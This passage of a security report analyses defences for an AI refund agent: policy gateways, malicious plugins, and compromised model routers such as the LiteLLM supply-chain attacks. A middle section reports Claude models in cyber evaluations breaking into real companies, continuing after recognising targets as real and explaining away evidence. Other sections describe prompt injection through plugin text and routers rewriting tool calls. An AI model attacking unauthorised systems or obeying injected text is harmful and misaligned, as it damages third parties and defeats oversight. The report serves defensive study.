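| Request | Approval above $500 | Credential limited to refunds on this customer's order | Gateway's comparison with the order record |
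|---|---|---|---|
| $450 on this order, to a new account | Not needed | Allows | Refuses |
| $450 on a stranger's order, to the stranger's card | Not needed | Refuses | Allows |
| $450 on this order, to the paying card, for the second time | Not needed | Allows | Refuses |
| $450 on this order, to the paying card, for a mixer that works | Not needed | Allows | Allows |

The second payment is a realistic risk. In an early pilot, Hagverdiyev saw an agent repeat a legitimate payment despite having a narrow scope, because a scope limits what an agent may do but not how often. The gateway catches the repeat only if the order record already includes the first refund. The record may not include it if the payment company's reply was lost, and preventing the repeat would then require something like AID-Guard's reservation.

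Like the $480 refund for the working kettle, the refund for a working mixer passes every check. AID-Guard would also pass it if the company's rules had approved it. Tong and colleagues make no claims about the quality of the policy or the user's real intent. The checks do limit the loss to one refund of at most $450, sent to the card used for the purchase.

The cap applies to each order, so it does little to limit total losses if an attacker hijacks the agent and the company has not tied refunds to customers who asked for them. At 40 checks a second, the gateway could approve 2,400 refunds a minute. With enough genuine $450 orders, these would total $1.08 million, each refund correctly paid to the card used for the purchase. Either a daily limit on total refunds or a rule that each refund needs an open complaint from that customer would stop this.

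A series of tool calls can also have a result that nobody authorised, even when each call is permitted. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorisation drift. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting slots in a calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, then searches the user's email for context and messages a colleague to reschedule. It has standing access to all three tools, but the user only asked it to check the calendar. Similarly, an agent at the refund company could look up one customer's order and include the order details in an email to another customer.

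Zhang and colleagues' remedy checks each call against the authority carried forward from earlier accepted steps. They tested it on 1,248 workflows they had built themselves. It missed none of the 1,008 that should have ended in a refusal, while the best simpler method missed 509. On a selected set of plans written by language models, it caught 92.8% of the violations, against 68.8% for the best alternative. The method takes the initial grant of authority as given, so if the company had authorised the agent to read every order and email anyone, the check would enforce that grant.

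### Breaches with no outside attacker

Between April and July 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, although nobody had planted text or hijacked a process. The models' developer, Anthropic, published the first public account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. Anthropic was testing how well the models could attack computer systems. Each exercise asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model attacked real systems.

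Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

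Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

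In July, Anthropic thought the incidents, in which models treated real systems as part of the exercise, were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It withdrew that view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also added a fourth incident, from January. The assessment attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real.

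Anthropic based its new interpretation mainly on what the models did and the reasoning they wrote down. It also examined their internal activations and reran them from points within the original transcripts. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the transcript included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate separately.

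When the agent itself is the threat, there is no outside attacker to block, so the fixes apply to the environment and the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before the tool call runs. It asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for another way when the intended one is closed. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

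Changes to the models have helped only partly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Checks that rely on a model's account of itself can also fail. One type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. The refund company's managers avoid this problem because they never see the model's explanation.

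Narrow credentials alone would not have contained these incidents. The open internet connection was a route outside the intended boundary, and AID-Guard's guarantees lapse when such a route exists. Mythos 5 also used credentials it had taken from somebody else. OWASP's roundup of incidents for the third quarter of 2026, as summarised by SC Media, recommends stronger network isolation as well as narrowly scoped credentials. For the refund company, that means blocking every outbound connection from the agent's machine except the few it needs. Otherwise a compromised agent could bypass the gateway and copy customers' order histories to any website.

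## Malicious plugins and tools

An agent's plugins can be tool servers, editor extensions or skills (text files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task). The gateway can refuse a bad request from a compromised refund agent, but a malicious plugin can do harm after the gateway has approved a legitimate request, because the plugin carries it out.

### Harm through code and harm through text

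A plugin's code usually runs with the agent's privileges. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool on the agent's machine can read and change the agent's memory, its stored documents and the files that hold its passwords. The tool normally sees the user's request and earlier tool calls only if the agent passes them as arguments.

The other route is the text that the model reads. An attacker can put instructions in a plugin's description, which the model reads when it chooses a tool, or in the plugin's output, which it reads afterwards. The description of the orders plugin might tell the model to include the customer's whole email with every lookup. The lookups would still work, but the plugin would collect text that it doesn't need. The plugin could also return a false order record. The gateway fetches its own copy of the record, so it would catch a refund based on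 the false one, unless it fetches that copy through the same plugin.

Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours, sorted by the property each one damages. This report adds the examples from the refund company.

| Property | Harmful behaviours | Example at the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the user's request and the agent's tool calls to an attacker; saving them locally to collect later; sending out the agent's stored files; searching for credentials; using those credentials for unauthorised requests | The orders plugin copies order histories to an outside server |
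| Integrity | Planting false records in the agent's memory or documents; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading further code to run | The email plugin writes a false refund rule into the agent's memory |
| Availability | Taking over the processor; taking over the graphics processor; replying slowly; encrypting files | The payments plugin takes 30 seconds over each job, so 600 workers finish at most 20 refunds a second |

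The list focuses on behaviour specific to agents and is not presented as complete. It omits plugins that alter legitimate requests, which may be the most expensive case for this company. For example, a manager approves $620 to one card, a worker passes the job to the payments plugin, and the plugin sends the payment company a different card number. The gateway has finished its work by then, so the company would find out only by comparing the payment company's records with its own approvals.

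### Where checks can sit

The first chance to check a plugin is at publication, when a marketplace can verify the publisher and scan the code. ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the OpenClaw assistant, required of publishers only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

Scanning has not made up for such light checks on publishers. Hu and colleagues tested conventional malware scanners, code-analysis programs and scanners made for agent tools on 1,300 malicious tools and on 5,727 real tools to which they had added harmful code. The scanners missed many of the malicious samples and flagged many harmless tools. All the malicious samples were artificial, so the error rates may differ for real attacks. But ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler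 op Windows* describes a skill from a real campaign in November 2026 that had passed three automated security checks and was still in a public directory.

When installing a plugin, the company can read the code and confirm who wrote it. For an email plugin, it can ask the email service which plugins the service publishes. For example, postmark-mcp, a tool server on the public JavaScript package registry npm, used the name of the email service Postmark. Postmark says it had never published its own MCP server on npm, so a company that asked would have learned that the package wasn't Postmark's.

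Once the plugin is in use, each protected action passes through the gateway before it reaches the plugin. After that, the company can observe only the network traffic leaving the plugin and the outside service's records. An update between installation and use can replace the code that the company reviewed, and many programs install updates automatically.

### Plugins that became harmful later

The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp sent email as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to the developer's address. A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found only working email code. Koi, which sells software security products, found the added line in September 2025. According to its report, the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and published it under the same name.

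At the refund company, the same change would copy every confirmation email to a stranger. The gateway would approve a message to the customer, and the plugin would then add the stranger as a second recipient. The model would receive a normal report of success.

The developer deleted the package after Koi asked about it, but deleting a package from a registry does not remove installed copies. The same problem followed a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills, waited for people to install the copies, and then added instructions for the agent to collect credentials and send them out. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that the security company Zenity had identified, but users still had to delete their installed copies.

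These attackers used text, whereas postmark-mcp relied on code. A skill needs no malicious program if the agent will use its own tools to follow the skill's instructions. An attacker can also change what a skill makes the agent do without editing the skill's text. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which a security firm published a harmless skill that pointed to a web page, then replaced the page after the skill had passed review.

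Attackers can also distribute malicious code as an update to a genuine publisher's plugin. On 29 October 2026, an attacker used a stolen internal credential to place altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The marketplace served the copies as a legitimate update for about 11 hours, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Early coverage said that Open VSX, a separate marketplace, had also carried a malicious copy, but TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, which covers Cursor's later incident report, says that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension was compromised.

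The harmful code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so the model did not have to select a tool. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the code sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. It also tried to give the attacker a lasting remote login, with scripts that would keep running after the user uninstalled the extension. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said in the article that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real."

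As a precaution, a company can wait before accepting any update. A company that waited a week would never have installed the altered extension. The same delay might not have been enough for postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) dates its upload to 15 September, and its entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, dates from 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Waiting also postpones security fixes, so a company needs a way to accept urgent ones early.

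### Installs, listings and victims

Published figures for these cases count different things, and none of them is a count of victims.

| Case | Reported figure | What it counts | What is known about victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 1,643 | Downloads in total | Koi guesses about 300 organisations |
| ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | Skills that Koi judged malicious | Not counted |
| skills.sh | 1.7 million | Installs of one family of skills, including repeats | Number unknown |
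| Claude Code extension in Cursor | At most 5,000 | Users who received an altered copy | No count of working remote logins |

Koi arrived at its figure of 300 organisations by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. The report calls this guesswork. The calculation counts every active download as a separate organisation, although one company's automated systems may download the package many times. The report also warns of email copied "for months", but the package had been on npm for less than two weeks when its entry appeared in the public database.

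Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. The Hacker News reports that 335 of the 341 belonged to a single campaign, so the figure does not represent hundreds of independent attackers. SlowMist, another security company, counted 472 malicious skills on ClawHub. The two totals cannot be compared as rates unless both companies examined the same set of skills, and the contents of an open marketplace change daily.

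Most of the malicious ClawHub skills targeted the user rather than the agent. Their documentation asked the user to install a "prerequisite" that was actually a password-stealing program. A listing therefore harmed nobody until someone installed the program.

Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected* says that Cursor confirmed an impact on 5,000 users, but in the post it quotes, Cursor wrote "at most 5,000". Receiving the extension did not mean that the attacker could log in. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's explanation that a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. This did not protect machines that already had remote login switched on.

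A malicious plugin can have many downloads but few known losses. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a 2025 extension with 54,000 downloads and one reported theft, of $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Other victims may not have noticed or reported their losses. For the refund company, the size of a campaign matters less than what its own plugin can reach, because installing one malicious payments plugin is enough to cause a loss.

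### Checking behaviour with ToolGuardian

If a publisher's name, a description and a scanner's approval are all weak evidence, a company can test what the plugin does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, built a system for this. It does not ask the plugin to declare a binding list of permissions. It treats the plugin's description as an untrusted claim and compares it with evidence from up to three further sources:

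- the requests that the plugin makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection;
- its effects in a test run with simulated outside services, including what data it sends and where;
- its source code, which may contain branches that the test run never reached.

If a document converter opened an undeclared network connection, the system would record the mismatch between its declared and actual behaviour. The system then uses written rules to decide whether to reject the plugin or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. It uses a second set of rules to check each call against what the current task allows. Both sets of rules depend on the software that enforces them, and the design assumes that a plugin cannot tamper with that software.

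The test set had 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. The malicious ones were altered versions of real tools and kept the original descriptions. The table shows the results for the paper's main set of rules. Each row adds to the evidence used in the row above.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 |
| Operating-system requests added | 5 | 0 |
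| Test run added | 6 | 0 |
| Source code added | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. They did best overall with the test run, classifying 88% of the tools correctly. Their F1 score, which falls when the rules miss malicious tools or reject harmless ones, was 0.86. Source code helped them catch one more malicious tool, but it also led them to reject two legitimate tools by revealing their powerful functions.

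The column for harmless tools makes the system look more usable than it would be, because the rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, at any level of evidence. After the test run, the rules rejected all but two of the malicious tools and admitted those two with a restriction or a warning, so the protection depends on how tight such restrictions are. With only 16 tools, one different decision would change the accuracy by about six percentage points.

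To test the checks on individual calls, Ravindran and Deochake wrote 20 scenarios, and the rules gave the right decision in all 20. They had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they say the result shows only that the rules work as intended. In a more informative experiment, they removed the rules about combinations of calls from a simpler version of the system. It handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. In one of the paper's examples, a harmless database tool reads records and a harmless project tool then posts them to an outside service. The refund company's orders and email plugins could leak data in the same way.

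A test run with a simulated email service would probably have exposed the change in postmark-mcp, because the service would have received the extra recipient. But the result applies only to the version tested, so the refund company would have to repeat the test before running version 1.0.16. It can do that only if updates wait for approval. A plugin that changes its behaviour on a certain date, or fetches new instructions later, could still pass the test.

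### The dispute over MCP's local mode

MCP lets a host application contact a tool server over a network or start one on its own machine. To start a local server, the host runs a command from its configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security and Anthropic, which created MCP, disagreed about whether this is a vulnerability.

The official software for building MCP applications runs the command it receives, so anyone who can influence the configuration of a product built with it may be able to run commands on the machine where that product runs. OX Security considered this a design flaw that should be fixed in the official software, because every product that uses the software inherits the behaviour. Anthropic considered the behaviour expected. In its view, local mode is meant to start programs, and each product's developers are responsible for keeping untrusted input out of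 the configuration.

Which side is right depends on who can write the configuration. If only an administrator can, local mode is about as dangerous as installing any other program. It is much more dangerous if a product accepts the command through a web form, or if an agent that reads hostile email can edit its own configuration file. OX Security's argument is persuasive for such products, since their developers may not realise that a setting is a command. However, a central fix would be hard to design, because a list of permitted commands would have to include the common programs that run plugin code, and those can run almost any other code too. Asking an administrator to approve each new command before its first run would protect more products but be somewhat less convenient.

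For the refund company, both positions lead to the same precautions. The agent's process should not have permission to write to the plugin configuration, and each local server should start in a restricted environment. Fixing local mode would not have prevented the plugin cases above, where the harmful material came from something users had chosen to install.

### What each control would have stopped

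The host keeps a pinned version of a plugin until somebody approves a newer one. A signed digest is a fingerprint of the plugin's files, digitally signed by the publisher, that lets the host detect a file the publisher did not approve. A permission manifest lists what a plugin may do, and the host enforces the list. Isolation means running each plugin separately, without access to the agent's files or other plugins. Outbound limits let a plugin connect only to named servers.

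The next table applies each control to the four cases. These are inferences from how the attacks worked, not test results.

| Control | Hidden recipient in postmark-mcp | Later instructions on skills.sh | Altered Claude Code extension | Fake prerequisites on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Stops it until someone approves 1.0.16 | Stops the later change | Stops the update | No effect |
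| Digest signed by the publisher | No effect | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Permission manifest | No effect | Little effect | Stops the remote login, if the editor enforces it | No effect |
| Isolation per plugin | No effect | Little effect | Stops the remote login | No effect |
| Outbound limits | No effect | Stop the agent sending credentials to the attacker | Stop the reports and the remote connection | May block the download |

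Pinning helps in the three cases that involved a change, provided someone examines the new version before approving it. A version number alone is a weak pin because an attacker who controls the marketplace can put different files under the same number. Pinning to a digest of the approved files prevents this substitution.

A signature helps only when the attacker lacks the publisher's key. The attacker in the Cursor incident could publish to the marketplace, but nothing suggests that they had one of Anthropic's signing keys. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as version 1.0.15. The signature also has to cover every file that runs. According to ID.nl, in the November 2026 campaign a genuine signed program loaded a malicious file that the attackers had placed beside it.

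Manifests and isolation do little against a skill made of text, because the agent follows the skill's instructions with its own permissions. The host would have to reduce those permissions while the agent follows the skill. Neither manifests nor isolation protects against the fake prerequisites, because the user ran them outside the plugin.

Only pinning has any effect on the hidden recipient. An email plugin legitimately has permission to send email, access to the message and a connection to the email service. The stolen copy left through that same connection, so a limit on outbound traffic would not have stopped it. A manifest could stop the copy only if it restricted the recipients of each message and something other than the plugin enforced it.

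The refund company can therefore give the last step to a small component of its own. This component would hold the email service's credential, build each message from the fields that the gateway approved, and send it. AID-Guard likewise gives the provider's credentials to a trusted component. The company would have to write and maintain that code, which is reasonable for the email and payments plugins because they carry out protected actions. The orders plugin only reads records, so isolating it and letting it connect only to the orders database would contain most of what it could do.

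## Compromised middleware between agent, model and tools

Whoever controls the middleware can read and change every conversation the agent has, whereas a malicious email plugin can misuse only email. Most research on compromised middleware concerns model routers, which give an agent one address for many models. Companies use them to switch between providers, keep the providers' keys in one place and control spending. LiteLLM, an open-source router that a company can run itself, had about 23 million downloads a week in October 2026, according to the security firm Socket, cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The refund company's middleware is this kind of router and also relays calls to the plugins.

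### How a router can change a tool call

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects a connection between two machines and lets each detect changes made in transit. But an agent that uses a router has no direct connection to the model provider. The router ends the agent's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, as Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). For the $620 espresso machine, the exchange works as follows.

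1. The agent encrypts the conversation for the router and includes a credential that the router issued.
2. The router decrypts the conversation, checks the credential and picks one of the company's accounts with a provider.
3. It attaches that account's key, encrypts everything again and sends it to the provider.
4. The provider encrypts the model's answer for the router. The answer proposes a refund of $620 to the card that paid.
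5. The router decrypts the answer, records the usage for billing, and encrypts the answer for the agent.

The router can replace the card number before it encrypts the answer in step 5. Neither connection reports an error, because nothing changed while the data was in transit. The agent's check of the router's certificate also succeeds, since it only confirms that the agent has reached the router. The host program accepts the altered call because it has the right fields in the right format. The agent would need the provider's original answer to notice the change, but the only copy it receives comes from the router.

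The router can alter the prompt as well, for example by adding a claim that a manager has verified a new card. It can also copy the conversation, which leaves no trace in the messages.

### Measurements of routers on sale

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers sold on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts, and 400 free ones from public communities. They used their own credentials as bait.

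| Behaviour | Routers (of 428) |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into answers | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers to avoid detection | 2 |
| Used the researchers' Amazon cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with the researchers' private key | 1 |

Nine of 428 is about 2%, but this is a poor estimate for routers used by established companies, since few would buy one from a marketplace seller. With only one bad router among the 28 paid ones, the sample also can't show whether paid routers are safer. Within the sample, 2% is a minimum, because a router can behave well during a test. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one router that began making changes only after 50 requests, and another that made them only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user. If the refund company tried the first router with 20 test refunds,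 it would find nothing wrong.

An honest operator can also expose its customers, for example by forwarding their traffic through someone else's relay. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, and strangers sent about 2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that providers bill for) through them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without anyone's approval, so an altered call would have run immediately.

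Counting bad routers does not show whether an agent would act on what they send. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested this with a router they controlled, an honest provider, and 400 malicious samples that they designed by hand. They divide the provider's answer r into the explanation a person reads and the tool calls that the agent executes:

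r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩

A router can change either part. The table shows the study's four levels of tampering, with equivalents from the refund company.

| Level | What the router does | Equivalent at the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replaces the whole answer with a malicious call | A refund to a stranger, with no explanation |
| 2 | Keeps the answer and appends a call | The correct refund, then another one |
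| 3 | Inserts a call and rewrites the explanation to match | A refund to a new card, with a plausible reason |
| 4 | Regenerates the answer with the same model, steering it toward the malicious call | As level 3, in wording closer to the model's own |

Without added protection, all four coding agents in the study (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) had a defence success rate of 0% at every level. This follows from how routers work, since the agents had nothing to compare the answer with. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second model helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack.

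The rewritten explanation in levels 3 and 4 would mislead a reviewer who relied on it, but not the refund company's managers, who never see it.

### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

An attacker can also take over a router that a company chose carefully and runs itself. On 19 March 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release process. LiteLLM believes the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to reach its publishing pipeline, according to its *Security Update* (2026). SOCRadar, a security company, traces the whole chain to one credential that its owner had replaced but not fully revoked.

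On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. They published version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions collected cloud credentials, remote-login keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started, even if nobody had started the router.

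A mistake in that file exposed the attack. The malicious code kept starting Python again, which ran the code again, until one developer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM. FutureSearch published his findings in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), where it says it was the first to alert PyPI.

PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, and LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM warned that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 might be affected. Its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the router, was safe because its components were pinned to specific versions. Help Net Security's article on command integrity gives a different cause, an attack that tricks software into downloading the wrong package, but LiteLLM's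 reports do not support this.

The number of companies that lost data is unclear. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. Some of that data may not have come through LiteLLM, since the malicious version of Trivy contained the same credential stealer.

### The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images and allowed only one account, tied to a laptop in its office, to publish (IT-Administrator, *LiteLLM*). These changes did not prevent a second malicious release seven months later. LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis on 23 October, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the sequence of events.

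| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | Someone at LiteLLM commits a file to a public repository. It contains the master key to a deployment of an experimental product, the LiteLLM Agent Platform. The team notices and flags the exposed keys, but nobody revokes the master key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token that belongs to the organisation's owner. With it, the attacker goes on to steal tokens from two engineers. |
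| Week of 19 October | LiteLLM relaxes its release rule so that any two engineers can trigger and approve a release. |
| 21 October | The attacker triggers a release with one stolen token and approves it with another. |

The owner's token gave access to every repository, although the platform needed it only to propose code changes. The release rule required two people, but the attacker had stolen both identities. According to IT-Administrator, the attacker also changed the release process to take source code from a repository whose name differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

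Reports from before 23 October give a different cause. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that someone had exploited a recently patched flaw in its internal router to get the engineers' tokens from the logs. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator repeated that explanation. LiteLLM (2026) later marked its first post as partly inaccurate or incomplete, and calls the 23 October analysis the "canonical source of truth".

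The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 UTC until about 13:20. Several Docker tags, including the one for the latest version, pointed to malicious images until 14:20. Companies that ran the official Docker image were safe in March but may not have been in October. The security firm Wiz reported about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, which again is not a count of victims.

The attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", according to LiteLLM's analysis, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. These keys let a router use its customers' accounts with model providers. The malicious code searched the router's database for them and collected cloud credentials and login files for several coding agents. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to.

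LiteLLM's reports on both incidents describe stolen credentials and do not mention altered tool calls. But the October release could also download and run further code, which could have changed answers on any router that ran it. Socket found no further code available to download when it checked on 21 October.

Flaws in a router can have similar results without a malicious release. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports a flaw that let any user, even with read-only access, take over the router, and another that let users redirect its requests to a server of their choice. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9.

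### Running the router in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a design that protects conversations even if an attacker controls the machine that runs the router. The part of the router that handles conversations runs in an enclave, a region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs it to produce an attestation.

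A small program beside the agent sends no text until it has requested the attestation, matched the fingerprint to one that the company has approved, and confirmed that the connection ends inside that enclave. It then sends the conversation to the enclave, which passes it unchanged to a provider whose address is part of the approved program. The rest of the machine still authenticates callers, chooses the provider account and handles billing. It exchanges 18 fields with the enclave, none of which can carry the conversation or name a network address.

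Xie and colleagues state the integrity goal as

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ negl(λ)

where b is what the agent sends, b′ is what the provider receives, r is the provider's answer and r′ is what the agent accepts. The right-hand side is a probability too small for an attacker to exploit. An attacker who controls the machine can still block a request, but cannot make the agent accept an altered answer. The attacker can also see how long the messages are, when they pass, and which provider handles them.

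In the researchers' tests, all four of Liu and colleagues' attack classes succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added about 6 milliseconds of local overhead per request, which is negligible for a model that takes seconds to answer. The code that handles conversations is 851 lines long, so a reviewer can read all of it.

Upkeep is probably a bigger burden than the delay. An attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless, so someone has to review each new version before the company approves its fingerprint. A company that approved new fingerprints automatically would gain little protection against a release like LiteLLM's in October. In a small trial, two coding agents searched the code for ten planted faults, and one found eight and the other found all ten.

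AEGIS would also have left the provider keys, that attacker's main target, exposed. The untrusted part of the machine stores the keys and supplies one to the enclave for each request, so malicious code on the machine could still steal them. The guarantees also do not cover dishonest providers, physical attacks, leaks through the processor's timing, or harmful calls that the model proposes, for example after a prompt injection.

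### Provider signatures and policy checks

Fu and colleagues conclude that providers should guarantee the integrity of their output. A provider could sign each answer with a private key, and the host program could check the signature before running any tool call. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that no provider enforced such protection between its models and clients.

The signature would have to cover the prompt as well as the answer. Otherwise, a router could alter the prompt and the provider would sign its answer to the altered version. The signature would also have to cover a value unique to each request, so that the router could not reuse an old answer. Companies often use routers to translate answers from one provider's format to another's, which would invalidate the signature. A signature also would not keep the conversation private.

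A company can add other defences without the provider's help. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocked any call its rules did not permit. It stopped every injected sample in their main test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless calls, according to Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. But a simulated attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time. Screening for unusual answers caught 89% of the plain injections. The researchers also tested a log that nobody can edit, which helps an investigation but does not stop a call.

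The refund company's gateway should do better than that gate because it can compare a proposed refund with an order record, whereas a coding agent usually has no independent record of which command it should run. This advantage depends on the lookup bypassing the compromised middleware. Otherwise, the attacker can change the card number in both the refund and the order.

### A refund with a changed payee

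Suppose the model correctly proposes refunding $620 to the card that paid for the espresso machine, but the middleware replaces that card with the fraudster's. If the gateway fetches the order over its own connection, it refuses this refund, like the $450 refund to a new account, because the money would not go back to the original card.

The attacker is more likely to succeed by naming a different order. Suppose the fraudster once bought a $450 stand mixer from the company. The middleware changes the order number, amount and card to match that purchase. All three agree with the order record, and the amount is too small to need a manager's approval. The gateway refuses the refund only if it has a rule that ties each refund to a complaint from the same customer and it reads the complaint directly from the email service.

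The table compares how well the defences work against five actions the middleware could take. It assumes that the provider's signature covers both the prompt and the answer, and that the attested router handles only traffic to and from the model. The entries are inferences from the designs, not test results.

| Action by the middleware | Provider signature | Attested router | Separate policy gateway |
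|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the payee in the model's answer | Detects it | Prevents it | Refuses the refund |
| Substitutes another genuine order | Detects it | Prevents it | Allows it, unless the refund must match a complaint |
| Adds a false statement to the prompt | Detects it | Prevents it | Ignores the statement and checks the resulting call |
| Copies customers' data from conversations | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |
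| Changes the payee after the gateway's approval | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row matters for the refund company because its middleware also relays calls to the plugins. After the gateway and a manager approve the $620 refund, a worker sends the job to the payments plugin through the middleware, which could change the card. To prevent this, the gateway can sign the approved order, amount and card, and the component that holds the payment credential can check the signature just before it pays. That component also needs a direct connection to the payment company. AID-Guard makes a similar check just before payment.

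If the company can adopt only one of the three defences, the separate gateway best protects its money. It also catches wrong payees that come from prompt injection, which the other two would pass on unchanged. To protect customers' data from the router, the company needs either the attested router or a direct connection to the provider. A direct connection is simpler for a company that uses only one provider.

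### When the policy gateway is the compromised middleware

Some routers also check policy. LiteLLM, for example, lets customers add "guardrails" that inspect requests. If the refund company used one product both to relay calls and to authorise them, an attacker who controlled that product could change the payee and then approve the change. The attacker could also skip the manager's approval and write a false entry in the log.

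The defences on the model's side would not help much. An attested router delivers the correct answer to the agent, but the agent then sends its refund request to the compromised gateway. A provider's signature helps only if some later component receives the signed answer and compares it with the payment.

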